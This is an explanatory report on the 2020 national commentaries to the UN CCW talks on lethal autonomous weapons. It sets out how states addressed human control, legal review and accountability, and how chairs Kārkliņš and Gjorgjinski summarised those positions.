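# The 2020 national commentaries on the guiding principles for autonomous weapons, and Ljupčo Gjorgjinski's summary of them

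## Who asked states for commentaries in 2020, and on what?

In March 2020 Jānis Kārkliņš, Latvia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, asked governments to explain in writing how they put eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons into practice. Kārkliņš was then chairing the UN talks on these weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. About thirty papers came back, most from single states, and they became known as the national commentaries. Kārkliņš wrote a first paper on the points they shared. Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia replaced him in late August 2020 and chaired the only formal session that the pandemic allowed that year. In April 2021 Gjorgjinski issued a Chairperson's Summary of the session and the written submissions.

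### The treaty and the Group

The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons which cause needless suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. Its prohibitions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A state joins by accepting the convention and at least two of the protocols. The laser protocol, of 1995, banned a weapon that no army had yet used in battle, which makes it an obvious precedent for states that want a protocol on autonomous weapons. The CCW had 125 parties at the end of 2020, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs in *The United Nations Disarmament Yearbook* (2021).

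CCW parties began to discuss autonomous weapons informally in 2014. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (the Group) has done this work. Any CCW party may take part, and observer states, international organisations and campaigners also attend. The Group's task is to explore and agree on possible recommendations. It decides by consensus, so a single party can keep a sentence out of a report. In 2019, for example, most delegations spoke of "human control" over weapons, but the phrase no longer appeared on its own in the Group's final report because the United States insisted on removing it. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the episode and the complaints that followed from Brazil and others.

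### The eleven guiding principles

This procedure produced the guiding principles. The Group drew up ten "possible guiding principles" in 2018. In 2019, chaired by Gjorgjinski, it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, on human-machine interaction, which is now third in the list. The CCW parties adopted all eleven, lettered (a) to (k), in November 2019.

Under principle (a), international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies in full to every weapon system, including autonomous ones. That law requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians (distinction), hold back when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain (proportionality), and take care in planning and carrying out attacks (precautions). Richard Moyes (2019), of the non-profit organisation Article 36, thought the principle added nothing, since everyone takes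 for granted that the law of war applies in war. He also thought it narrowed the debate by leaving out human rights law, which governs the use of force outside armed conflict.

Under principle (b), humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. This responsibility covers the weapon's whole life cycle, from design to use. An army therefore could not excuse an unlawful strike by blaming the software. But responsibility for a weapon is different from control over it, so a commander might be fully responsible for a system that nobody could stop once it was launched.

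Under principle (c), which covers the human part in the weapon's operation, human-machine interaction should ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. This interaction can take various forms and come at various stages, and the amount and quality needed depend on factors such as the setting and the system's capabilities. The neutral phrase "human-machine interaction" let states avoid choosing between terms they had fought over. The United States prefers "human judgement", and Australia had also objected that "control" is open to contradictory readings. But (c) sets no minimum. An officer could not learn from it whether to approve each target, to watch the weapon with a means of stopping it, or only to fix the area and hours of its operation beforehand. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, endorsed a description of (c) as "a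 placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere" in its *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020). The Campaign wants a treaty, but its reading of (c) is hard to dispute here.

Principle (d) says that states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using any new weapon system, including by operating it within a responsible chain of human command and control. This reflects a worry about an "accountability gap", where an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm and no person can be held responsible. The commander may not have foreseen what the weapon would do, and the engineers may have known nothing about the circumstances of the attack. Delegations still disagreed in 2019 about whether autonomy would create such a gap, according to Gjorgjinski's summary of that year's talks, an addendum to the United Nations' *Report of the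 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019).

Under principle (e), a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must review whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Parties to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already have this duty under Article 36. The wording of (e) closely follows Article 36 without mentioning it, but refers only to obligations that states already have. A country outside the Protocol, such as the United States, could therefore accept (e) without taking on new obligations. In 2019, many states put a good deal of trust in these legal reviews. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that Austria was less sure, because each state conducts the reviews at its own discretion and they build no common standard. A panel of scientists that follows the talks added that functions based on machine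 learning are hard to review at all.

The remaining principles took up less of the later debate. States that develop or acquire these weapons should consider physical security, protection against hacking and false data, and the risk that the weapons spread or reach terrorists (f). Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, testing and deployment (g). States should also consider whether the technology could help them comply with the law (h). Russia and the United States had pressed this idea, arguing that autonomy can make force more precise, but Brazil, Chile and Pakistan thought the technology more likely to undermine the law. Policy makers should not describe the technology as if it were human (i), and nothing done in the CCW should hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology (j). The CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the subject because it seeks to balance military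 necessity and humanitarian concerns (k).

The principles are not binding. The Group affirmed them without prejudice to later discussions, and states soon put them to different uses. France and Germany presented them as a political declaration through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic initiative. Article 36 remarked that this allowed the two governments to argue that they had delivered the declaration they had promised, although the text had not changed.

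### What the Group still owed

The Group had undertaken to use the guiding principles, along with its earlier conclusions and further legal, military and technical work, as a basis for recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development of aspects of the normative and operational framework" for autonomous weapons. "Normative" refers to rules and "operational" to the practice of armed forces. The phrase leaves open whether the rules would be binding. Without that vagueness, the states that wanted a treaty and those that found existing law sufficient could hardly have agreed on it. Delegations still argued at length over the word "development", because developing existing law, unlike clarifying or considering it, suggests that it needs additions. The Group left the decision on the word to the November 2019 meeting of the CCW parties, who kept it. The recommendations were due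 at the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021.

Gjorgjinski influenced what followed more than the dates of his two terms suggest. The Group had seven official days in 2019, and he added three days of informal meetings. For one of these he circulated draft conclusions as sub-points under each guiding principle, and his United Nations summary notes that delegations were already discussing how to put the principles into practice at the national level. He proposed that the Group spend 2020 on legal, technological and military questions and turn to the framework itself in 2021. So the idea of building on the principles was already circulating before Kārkliņš became chair. Kārkliņš added the request that each state do this in writing.

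### Kārkliņš's request

Kārkliņš explained the plan at a seminar that Brazil held at its Naval War College in Rio de Janeiro on 20 February 2020. FUNAG, a foundation of the Brazilian foreign ministry, published the speech in the proceedings, *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Kārkliņš told the audience that he could not make countries change their positions. He took his model from human rights, which he also covered for Latvia in Geneva. The expert bodies that monitor the UN human rights treaties sometimes write commentaries on how states should implement a particular provision. He suggested inviting states to write commentaries on the eleven principles.

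The analogy is loose, because a treaty body interprets a state's binding obligations from outside, while here each government would interpret non-binding principles for itself. Kārkliņš wanted common approaches rather than an authoritative interpretation. He hoped these would emerge once states had described their own, and that they would give some guidance for the framework. They would also contribute to a draft of the final report for 2021. He wanted the 2020 session to end with a short procedural report and to annex the draft to it, with the agreed passages in place and gaps marked for the rest. He had in mind the CCW experts' earlier work on cluster munitions, which had produced no result, after which the subject disappeared from the CCW.

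According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, Kārkliņš sent the invitation on 24 March. A non-paper (an unofficial discussion document) by him dates from the same month. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quoted the request in its reply of 20 May. Kārkliņš asked states for recommendations on the "normative and operational framework", a phrase from the Group's mandate. To that end, he invited each state to describe, in a commentary or working paper, its "operationalization" of the principles, meaning how it puts them into practice in its own country.

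A government could answer that request by reporting what its armed forces and ministries already did, or by proposing what all states ought to do, and the replies differed accordingly. The United States went through the principles one at a time in its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020). Brazil sent a roadmap of four "paths", with a binding protocol at the end, and a separate paper of working definitions. Many states also addressed the prior question of what status the principles had.

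That question had come up publicly at an online forum that Germany held on 1 and 2 April, with more than 300 people registered from 70 countries. *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany's online forum* (Geyer and Acheson, 2020) describes the forum in detail. Kārkliņš presented his request there and suggested, in a personal capacity, that the Group concentrate on keeping humans in control of lethal force and leave aside technical discussion of weapon systems. The American speaker, Amanda Wall, welcomed the call for commentaries, but Pamela Moraga of Chile did not. She argued that the principles were the least that states had been able to agree on and were meant to guide the Group, and that implementing them nationally would treat them as binding norms and as ends in themselves. She also feared that the exercise would shift the debate towards states developing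 autonomous weapons and away from those that wanted to prohibit them.

Her second objection seems the stronger, since a commentary on national practice is easiest for a government that has some practice to describe. France took a middle position. It said the Group should examine in detail principle (c), which the whole panel regarded as the central one, and that states could meanwhile exchange experience on matters such as legal review. Chile eventually replied in a joint paper with eight other states.

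### A disrupted summer and a new chair

The Group was due to meet from 22 to 26 June and again from 10 to 14 August 2020, but the pandemic prevented the June session. Kārkliņš had planned the written exercise as preparation for the meetings, but for some months it became the Group's main business. He wrote to delegations again on 29 May. Governments and civil society had until 1 August to reply, according to *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a page kept by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

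Finland was early with a "food-for-thought paper", which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists under 1 June. Germany followed on 24 June. Others missed the deadline by weeks. The Italian and Israeli commentaries are dated 31 August and the American one 1 September. By then the August session had also been delayed, and the Group met from 21 to 25 September, partly in Geneva and partly online.

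It met under a different chair, Gjorgjinski. His letter as new chair is dated 27 August, although the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs counts his term only from mid-September. Neither that office nor Bruun, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's chapter on the year 2020, gives a reason for the change. Kārkliņš issued the request and wrote the commonalities paper, the first digest of the replies. In its opening statement on 21 September, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the United States thanked Gjorgjinski for "stepping in" and credited Kārkliņš with both the request and the paper.

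### How many replied

Published counts of the replies differ. Bruun gives 23 commentaries and working papers, from 26 states, the Non-Aligned Movement (a large bloc of mainly developing countries) and civil society organisations. Minor (2020), in *'Autonomous' weapons*, a paper for Article 36, counts 30 from states alone. The document lists explain at least part of the difference. *Maintaining momentum during the pandemic* (2020), which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published just before the September meeting, names 28 states that had written individually. One paper from the Non-Aligned Movement and a joint paper by nine states bring the total to 30, if Germany and Brazil, which wrote two papers each, are counted once each. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* has no papers from three of the 28, Colombia, Panama and Sweden. Bruun refers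 readers to the UN meeting website, whereas Minor also used papers circulated by email, so some replies probably reached the UN site late or not at all.

The higher figure is the better guide to how many states took part. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand submitted the joint paper. Six of them sent no separate paper, and including them brings the number of countries individually named on a paper to 34, a little over a quarter of the CCW's parties. The Non-Aligned Movement spoke for many more. China, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States replied, as did Russia, although it wanted the meetings postponed until 2021. Neither list includes a separate paper from India or Pakistan, which both spoke repeatedly at the September session.

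## What did states write about human control, legal review and accountability?

Almost every state that replied wrote about the human role in using these weapons, the subject of principle (c), according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which read all the state papers (*Statement to the CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). States disagreed about what a person must do, and when, for an attack by an autonomous weapon to be acceptable.

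### Control, judgement and teaming

The United States treated a weapon as a means of carrying out human intent, which should make the strikes a commander intends more likely and unintended strikes less likely. Minor notes that Israel described weapons in similar terms. The idea goes back at least to a United States working paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), which also called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On this view, a good weapon's effects match what the commander intended, and nobody necessarily has to steer it, watch it or approve each target.

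In its commentary, the United States held that three uses of autonomy can be lawful: homing in on a target that a person has already picked, helping a commander decide what to strike, and selecting and attacking targets that the operator did not know of when switching the weapon on. Most of the disagreement is about the third use, although armies already accept it in some settings. The United States gave the example of an active protection system, which shoots down incoming projectiles even though its crew cannot know beforehand which ones will come.

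The nine states behind the joint commentary, among them Austria, Brazil, Germany and Ireland, started from human control instead. Human Rights Watch (2021) quotes their text as Ireland presented it to the Group. The nine wanted to assess, among other things, whether people can supervise the weapon, interrupt or deactivate its autonomous functions, and stop it from redefining its mission without human validation. They also wanted limits on area and time so that planning decisions, including legal assessments, still hold when the attack happens, which means a commander's lawful intention at launch would not be enough. Ireland added that control is tied to ethical concerns as well as legal ones.

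In a paper that Venezuela submitted on its behalf, the Non-Aligned Movement opposed leaving life-and-death decisions to machines and called for a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. Cuba, Panama and Portugal raised the same objection in their own papers. Because Portugal is a NATO member, its objection suggests that the moral argument had support beyond the states that usually press for a ban.

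In its 2021 paper, Russia accepted that humans must keep control, but it wanted each state to decide what form that control took, and it denied that direct operation was the only effective form. It therefore committed itself to very little by endorsing "control". The United States avoided the word but listed fairly detailed duties for commanders. China told the September session that it favoured a binding instrument containing regulations.

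The United Kingdom gave a strong assurance of human control but opposed new law. The UK Ministry of Defence (2021) told the organisation Article 36 that British weapons would always operate under human control and that none would be able to attack targets without it. Moyes (2020), in *UK policy on autonomous weapons*, argued that Britain's opposition to regulation obscured much useful detail on control in the government's own statements. Britain added an expert paper, *The human role in autonomous warfare*, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists under 18 November 2020, two months after the session. Article 36, in its *Letter to the UK government*, welcomed the paper and asked to discuss it with the ministry.

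British policy also uses the phrase "human-machine teaming", which *It Takes a Village* (2020), a paper on the UK position, treats as nearly equivalent to "meaningful human control". Teaming, however, describes a division of work, in which software might search a wide area and a person might assess what it finds. A team can perform well even if nobody has settled who has the final say, which is the main question in "control".

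In its May commentary, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots preferred "control" to "judgment" and "intervention", which it argued imply a weaker human role. It said "meaningful" was there to ensure that the control has substance. Human Rights Watch (2020) likewise called "control" the stronger and broader term. A person can exercise judgement once, before launch, and have no power over what follows, whereas control normally implies some ability to affect the outcome.

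The underlying legal disagreement is over whether international humanitarian law already requires human control. The United States, in *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), said that the law contains no requirement of "human control" as such. In its view, weapons must be used in accordance with distinction, proportionality and precautions, however the user achieves that. If this is right, a general duty of control would be a new rule that states would have to agree to. If the duty is already implicit in the law, a weapon beyond human control is unlawful today and a treaty would only spell that out. The American reading is closer to the letter of the law, which does not mention control. But the law does require people to assess particular attacks, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so for a weapon whose behaviour they could neither foresee nor limit.

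States were still negotiating the wording five years later. Brazil (2025) reported growing support for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes both "judgement" and "control".

### Limits and technical measures

States agreed more readily on particular measures. In October 2020, Minor counted these measures for Article 36 across 30 state commentaries and working papers. At least 14 mentioned limits on the area and time in which a weapon may operate. At least 14 suggested technical means such as a communication link, recall, supervision or self-destruction. More than ten discussed whether users can predict or foresee what a weapon will do.

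These figures count papers that discuss a subject, and a state that discusses a time limit has not necessarily agreed to be bound by one. Minor warns that citing a paper does not imply that its government shares Article 36's conclusions. The joint commentary counts as one paper, although it asks for limits of area and time on behalf of nine countries.

Other proposals had fewer backers. Austria and Portugal suggested limiting the task a weapon carries out and the settings in which armed forces use it. Spain, Sweden and the nine states brought up limiting the types of target. Switzerland proposed restricting a weapon's target profile (the stored pattern its sensors look for) according to the surroundings. Seven states, among them Finland, Israel and Japan, observed that the right level of control varies with the weapon and the circumstances, which is sensible but makes a common minimum harder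 to define.

The American measures mostly concern preparation. Engineers should test a system to ensure that it performs as anticipated, and the authorities should certify that operators are trained to use it. The interface should provide feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Minor was wary of the technical proposals, and in an earlier version of her analysis she remarked that some of them were merely imagined. She argued that a self-destruct mechanism can help enforce a time limit but is not itself a principle of control, and that states should first agree on what people must do. Her argument seems right about self-destruction, but recall is different because it lets a person act on something learned after launch, which no limit fixed in advance allows.

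### One weapon under each position

A commander might send a small aircraft with a warhead to a square of land five kilometres on each side for two hours. The aircraft circles until its sensors match the stored heat and outline of an armoured vehicle. At launch, nobody knows which vehicles it will find there.

Under the American proposals, the commander does most of the work before launch. The commander must intend to attack only military objectives and have good reason to think the weapon is reliable enough to do so. Expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The commander assesses this using what they know about civilians in the square during those two hours, the number of enemy vehicles likely to be there, and the weapon's performance, including how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one.

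Suppose the weapon wrongly matches one civilian lorry in fifty. If five civilian lorries cross the square, the expected number of wrong matches is 0.1, and if 500 cross, it is ten. The same weapon with the same settings could be lawful over one road but not another. The commander must also take feasible precautions, which the United States says "may include" monitoring and self-destruction. The American text therefore does not rule out a weapon that is out of contact for the whole two hours, although a commander who could easily have monitored it might have trouble explaining why nobody did.

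The nine states would also ask for human supervision while the weapon is in the air. If a convoy of refugees enters the square after an hour, the assessment made at launch is out of date, and someone should be able to call the weapon off. The International Committee of the Red Cross wrote in a working paper (ICRC (2019)) that such supervision requires awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so, such as a communication link. An operator with a working radio but no picture of the road would lack awareness, and enemy jamming would remove the means to intervene. The commander could then shorten the flight or shrink the square to make a change in circumstances less likely, but nobody would be able to respond if one occurred.

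The Non-Aligned Movement sees a problem earlier, because a match between sensor data and a profile determines which crew dies. The treaty it wanted might prohibit this weapon or only regulate it, depending on where negotiators drew the line. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots proposed a treaty that could prohibit weapons that select and attack people, even under meaningful human control, and would allow others only with such control. That treaty might allow the anti-vehicle weapon if its limits were tight enough and its operator understood its profile, but not if engineers replaced the vehicle profile with one for human body heat.

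Russia's position is the least demanding for the user, since a government could decide that setting the area and the two hours counts as control. The British assurance, which rules out attacks without human control, is harder to apply because the ministry's sentence leaves unclear whether limits set before launch are enough control.

### Reviewing weapons whose behaviour can change

The United States gave a detailed account of legal review, although it is not a party to Additional Protocol I and does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which would bind even non-parties. It called its own practice "robust" and recommended that lawyers take part throughout development, while engineers can still change the design, and give a formal opinion at the end. It also recommended that lawyers review a weapon again if engineers modify it or commanders plan to use it in a significantly different way.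 It said lawyers should know from realistic tests what effects the weapon is likely to have in different settings.

The reviewers ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether its intended uses can be lawful. The second test is easy to pass, because the weapon only has to be *capable* of use that respects distinction and proportionality. The circling aircraft in the example would pass if it worked over an empty desert. A review can therefore clear a weapon and still leave the commander with the hardest judgement, which is whether its use would be lawful at a particular place and time.

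The United States also suggested comparing new weapons with existing ones that the law does not prohibit. It rightly noted that armed forces have used autonomous functions for decades, which is a reason not to treat every such weapon as unprecedented. But if the new part of a weapon is software that has learned from data, a comparison with older homing weapons reveals little about that part.

Such software is hard to review because a test is evidence about a weapon only if the weapon later behaves as it did in the test. Software that has learned to recognise vehicles from sample images may respond unexpectedly to snow, camouflage or a type of lorry missing from the samples, and no test programme can cover every combination. If the software keeps learning after delivery, it will no longer be the version the lawyers approved. The American rule that modifications need a new review would help,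 but the American text does not specify how much learning counts as a modification.

Several governments raised some form of this worry. Minor reports that Switzerland was concerned about systems that might "evolve" and Sweden about ones that might "set their own goals". Germany and Spain raised explainability, meaning that people can find out why a system did what it did. Austria, Germany and the Netherlands linked users' understanding of a weapon directly to compliance with the law. If compliance depends on that understanding, some systems could not be used however well they scored in trials. The Campaign drew this conclusion and wanted to prohibit weapons too complex for their users to understand.

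The United States proposed that states exchange good practices on legal reviews and, where appropriate, the reviews of particular weapons, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrecy. In 2024 the Russian Federation similarly accepted a voluntary exchange of practices, but it rejected a universal mandatory mechanism, arguing that states already regulate reviews well at national level. Given the exceptions in the US proposal, governments would probably share their procedures but withhold test results, which another government would need to judge the quality of a review.

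### Commanders, states and designers

The American commentary is also the fullest on accountability. The United States wrote that a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, including with autonomous weapons, and that individuals are responsible for their own decisions, which using a machine does not excuse. It added that "smart" weapons, like "dumb" ones, cannot violate the law, because the law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals. Almost the same sentence appears in the Group's later draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*.

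In practice this relies heavily on the chain of command. The United States listed military discipline, procedures for reporting and investigating incidents, and punishment where appropriate. It added testing, training and written doctrine, which give commanders a standard that a court or a superior can hold them to. France took a similar approach to principles (b) and (d). In a paper the following year (France (2021)), it summed up this approach as maintaining a chain of responsibility, command and internal control.

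One argument for counting designers and developers among those responsible is that a commander may have had no way to detect the fault that caused the harm. Principle (b) supports this, because it extends human responsibility across a weapon's whole life cycle. The United States named designers, developers and the officials who authorise a purchase among the people who can be responsible. But it limited this to "decisions governed by IHL" (international humanitarian law), and added that a person's duties depend on their role and authority. A programmer who picks sample images in peacetime may never make such a decision, so the US list may cover few engineers.

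Two further American proposals narrow responsibility. Under the first, investigators must judge a decision on the information available at the time. Under the second, unintended harm to civilians from accidents or malfunctions is not a violation "as such". Both also apply to other weapons, and it would be harsh to convict an officer for a fault that nobody could have found. But the circling aircraft might destroy a bus because of a software flaw, even though the commander relied on sound test results and the engineers broke no rule. The state may then have committed no wrongful act under the law of war. Strictly, this is not an accountability gap, since a gap presupposes *unlawful* harm, but the passengers' families would still have nobody to hold responsible.

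This is the best argument for the position of Colombia and Ireland, which told the September session that human control is itself a means to accountability. Someone who could have stopped the attack and did not is easier to hold responsible than someone who relied on a certificate. But control does not remove the problem, because an operator who has ten seconds to overrule a machine may be blamed for its faults.

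### A result or a starting point?

States also differed over what the guiding principles were for. France and Germany had presented them as a declaration through the Alliance for Multilateralism, which encouraged states to promote their "worldwide application" and so treated the principles as ready for use. France later drew on its earlier working papers to group measures under individual principles, and recommended those measures to other CCW parties.

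The Non-Aligned Movement thought a text without prohibitions could at most be a step towards a treaty. The nine states in the joint commentary saw value in combining prohibitions with positive obligations, which are duties to do certain things when designing or using a weapon. Germany, one of the nine, promoted the principles abroad but still thought they needed a good deal of further work.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots shared the objection that Chile had raised at Germany's online forum. It wrote that the principles were "never supposed to be an end in themselves" or to provide the structure for the Group's work. The United States did not answer the Campaign directly, but its commentary called the principles a "foundation" for the Group's future work and a guide for states developing these technologies. It also described them as a framework whose parts support one another. For example,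 clarifying how the law applies under (a) helps lawyers carry out the reviews under (e), and those reviews are an occasion to consider human-machine interaction under (c) and risks under (g).

The Campaign and the United States agreed that the principles were unfinished but disagreed about how to finish them. The United States drafted conclusions for the Group to adopt, most of which restate existing law or describe good military practice. The Campaign wanted a treaty that would prohibit some weapons, and it attributed the lack of one chiefly to Russia and the United States.

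## How did the two chairs condense what states had said?

Kārkliņš and Gjorgjinski each condensed this material into a single text. Kārkliņš's paper, *Commonalities in national commentaries on guiding principles*, draws only on what states had written, while Gjorgjinski's Chairperson's Summary also covers the debate at the September 2020 meeting.

### The commonalities paper

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists the commonalities paper under 1 September, while Reaching Critical Will dates it to 15 September. The UN office lists the Non-Aligned Movement's paper under 16 September, so Kārkliņš may have written without seeing every reply in its final form. He identified six recurring points. Bruun sets them out, and most of them are close to one of the guiding principles.

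| Recurring point in the commentaries | Nearest guiding principle |
| --- | --- |
| International humanitarian law applies to these weapons and regulates their use | (a) |
| The principles apply throughout a weapon's life cycle | (b), which already extends human responsibility that far |
| More work is needed on the type and extent of human involvement or control that the law requires | (c), which sets no minimum |
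| States need national measures to ensure that they can use the weapons lawfully | None directly, though (d) and (g) call for some such measures |
| Legal reviews must pay particular attention to the technology's unusual features | (e), which requires the review |
| The CCW is still the right framework for the work | (k) |

After six months of writing, states had mostly returned to what they had accepted in 2019. The newest item is the call for national measures, which states made partly because Kārkliņš had asked each government what it did at home.

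The point about human control amounts to agreement that the question is open, which has some value. Minor, who wanted far more from the Group, thought it significant that states generally saw this as the core area for further work. But each side could use the sentence for its own purposes. Wareham (2020), in *Statement on Options for the Way Forward*, cited it to the September meeting on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots as a reason to prepare treaty negotiations. The United States could as easily have cited it in support of its own proposal to clarify what existing law demands. Kārkliņš had also written "involvement or control", so states did not have to choose between the two words. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reused the sentence in its account of the week, *Diplomatic talks re-convene* (2020), it kept "control" but left out "involvement".

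Kārkliņš's paper ends with the six points, but it also discusses human control in more detail. Bruun draws on this discussion and on the meeting to report some further agreement. States saw control as a means of complying with the law rather than an end in itself. They thought it depended heavily on context and that governments could implement it through various national steps. They also described it as a process that runs through a weapon's life cycle rather than a single action. This last idea suits a government that does most of its work before launch, because testing and training then count towards control even if nobody can intervene during the attack.

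Kārkliņš did not hide the disagreements either, Bruun notes, including the one over the status of the guiding principles.

Even so, a list of agreed points omits any proposal that a few states oppose, however many others support it. Minor found limits of time and area in nearly half of the state papers, but the six points include no such limit. They also omit the objection to machines making life-and-death decisions and the Non-Aligned Movement's demand for a treaty. Someone who read only the six points would not learn that these proposals were under consideration or who had made them.

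Such a list also leaves out states' reasons. One state may prefer the CCW because it wants a treaty and the main military powers are parties, and another because it opposes a treaty and any single party can block a decision there. Both can endorse the sixth point, but the endorsement of the state that wants a treaty has a time limit. Wareham told the Group on 24 September that if the Review Conference of December 2021 could not launch negotiations, it would be time to find another forum. On 26 September, the day after the session closed, the Austrian foreign minister invited all states to a meeting on the subject in Vienna in 2021.

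Kārkliņš had a good reason for his method, though. He wanted material for a report that the Group would have to adopt by consensus, so one determined opponent could keep out a proposal that many states backed. Minor recommended a different use of the same papers, in which states that shared a position would develop it together in joint submissions, as nine states had already done in their commentary, whether or not the whole Group could agree on anything.

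### The meeting of 21 to 25 September

France, the United States and most other states had favoured the meeting's mixed format, with some delegates in Geneva and others online. Others, including Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela, had objected to it, citing time differences and unequal access to technology. The Campaign counted 56 participating states, compared with an average of 90 at the eight earlier meetings, and thought the most likely reason for the drop was that registration had opened only days before. Egypt, one of the 56, has signed the CCW but is not a party to it. Russia did not attend. The meeting took no decisions.

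Kārkliņš, the former chair, presented his paper on 23 September. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists nineteen states and Human Rights Watch as speakers in the exchange that followed. Four of those states (Algeria, Bulgaria, India and Pakistan) had not submitted a paper of their own. China, Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom had submitted papers but did not speak on this item.

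Docherty (2020) responded first, in *Statement on Commonalities*, for Human Rights Watch. She acknowledged that the exercise had made the week's discussions more substantive. Her list of common points was more ambitious than Kārkliņš's. It began with the term "human control", followed by the components of control that states kept mentioning. She sorted these into three kinds: what the operator knows, what engineers build into the weapon, and where, when and against what the weapon may operate. For the circling aircraft above, these would include the operator's understanding of the stored vehicle profile, the radio link, and the limits of five kilometres and two hours. Docherty thought no single component was enough, though they often work in tandem. She also reported growing interest in combining prohibitions with positive obligations.

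Chile also offered a list, which according to Bruun included the need for legally binding rules and the application of international criminal law and human rights law as well as humanitarian law. It also included the Martens Clause, a provision in the CCW's preamble and several other treaties under which people remain protected by "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". On 23 September, Chile spoke only in the exchange on Kārkliņš's paper. Human Rights Watch quotes two prohibitions Chile proposed that day, one on weapons "that cannot be controlled by humans" and the other on weapons that make life-or-death decisions. Both would apply to design and development as well as deployment.

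Bruun reports that most states welcomed Chile's effort to look for consensus, but not all agreed with the list. They could hardly all have agreed, because several delegations spent the same week arguing against binding rules. Kārkliņš had called a point common if hardly anyone would dispute it, whereas Chile seems to have used the word for positions that many states shared. Chile's list was more informative about what a treaty might contain, but the Group could not have adopted it.

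### The split over a treaty

Austria, Chile and Costa Rica thought it was time to start negotiating. Iraq, speaking for the Arab states, called for a treaty with both prohibitions and restrictions and said that other measures could not replace one. China wanted regulations, but it suggested that the Group follow the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which bans those weapons.

France, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States called a new treaty "premature". Delegations that shared this view proposed political declarations, compilations of existing law, and collections of good practice, especially on legal review. The Campaign replied that these measures were themselves premature and should come after a treaty. The disagreement was partly about what should come first, but more about whether a treaty was needed. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States considered existing humanitarian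 law adequate, while Brazil and Venezuela did not.

Both sides appealed to the speed of technical change. In its statement on options, the United States warned against writing down conclusions that new technology would soon make obsolete, and preferred a format that the Group could keep revising. Colombia wanted binding rules in place before armed forces deployed such weapons, and Pakistan said that advances in artificial intelligence should not outpace regulation. The American concern is a good reason to keep detailed technical standards out of a treaty. It has less force against rules about what people must do, such as a duty to be able to call off an attack, because these need not mention any particular technology.

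States also disagreed about whether the weapons would do good or harm. Pakistan argued that governments will go to war more readily if they no longer risk their own soldiers. Australia, France, Israel, Japan and the United States expected the weapons to reduce human error and improve decisions. Bruun observes that all five were working on autonomous weapons, which gives them a stake in the question as well as some knowledge of it. Delegations could still agree that any limits should apply to how armed forces use the technology, not to the technology itself.

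They made less progress on definitions, the area where the Netherlands thought the Group had advanced least. Germany and Ireland argued that "lethal" should not be a defining feature, because whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it. The United States, Austria, Pakistan and South Africa agreed, making this one of the few questions on which states did not divide into their usual camps.

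### Gjorgjinski's plans for further work

Gjorgjinski wanted the Group to keep working between formal sessions. He proposed appointing "friends of the chair", delegates who lead informal consultations on a chair's behalf, and creating three work streams on legal, technological and military questions. He had recommended the same subjects for 2020 when he chaired the talks in 2019. He also circulated a non-paper. In *Building towards a common solution* (2020), Article 36 welcomed the non-paper's reference to the elements of human control as the core of the Group's work, and conceded that there was no consensus in the CCW to negotiate a treaty.

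Cuba spoke twice on the proposal for friends of the chair, and Austria, Costa Rica, France, Pakistan and Venezuela once each. The United States supported work between sessions but said it understood "the need for this work to be as inclusive as possible", which suggests that other delegations had raised the point. Including everyone would have been difficult, because a large foreign ministry can send a lawyer, an engineer and an officer to three parallel groups, while a small mission in Geneva may have one diplomat for all of disarmament. Pakistan and Venezuela had already objected that online meetings put some states at a disadvantage, and three sets of meetings would have made this worse. The work streams did not begin in 2020.

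### The Chairperson's Summary

After the 2019 session, Gjorgjinski wrote a summary to accompany a report that the whole Group adopted, and he described it as complementing the report's conclusions. There was no such report for 2020, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs marks as "No report due to COVID-19" in its table of the Group's reports. The Chairperson's Summary of 19 April 2021 is the closest substitute, but it is not binding and has the status of a working paper, like the papers from Brazil and the United Kingdom in the same series.

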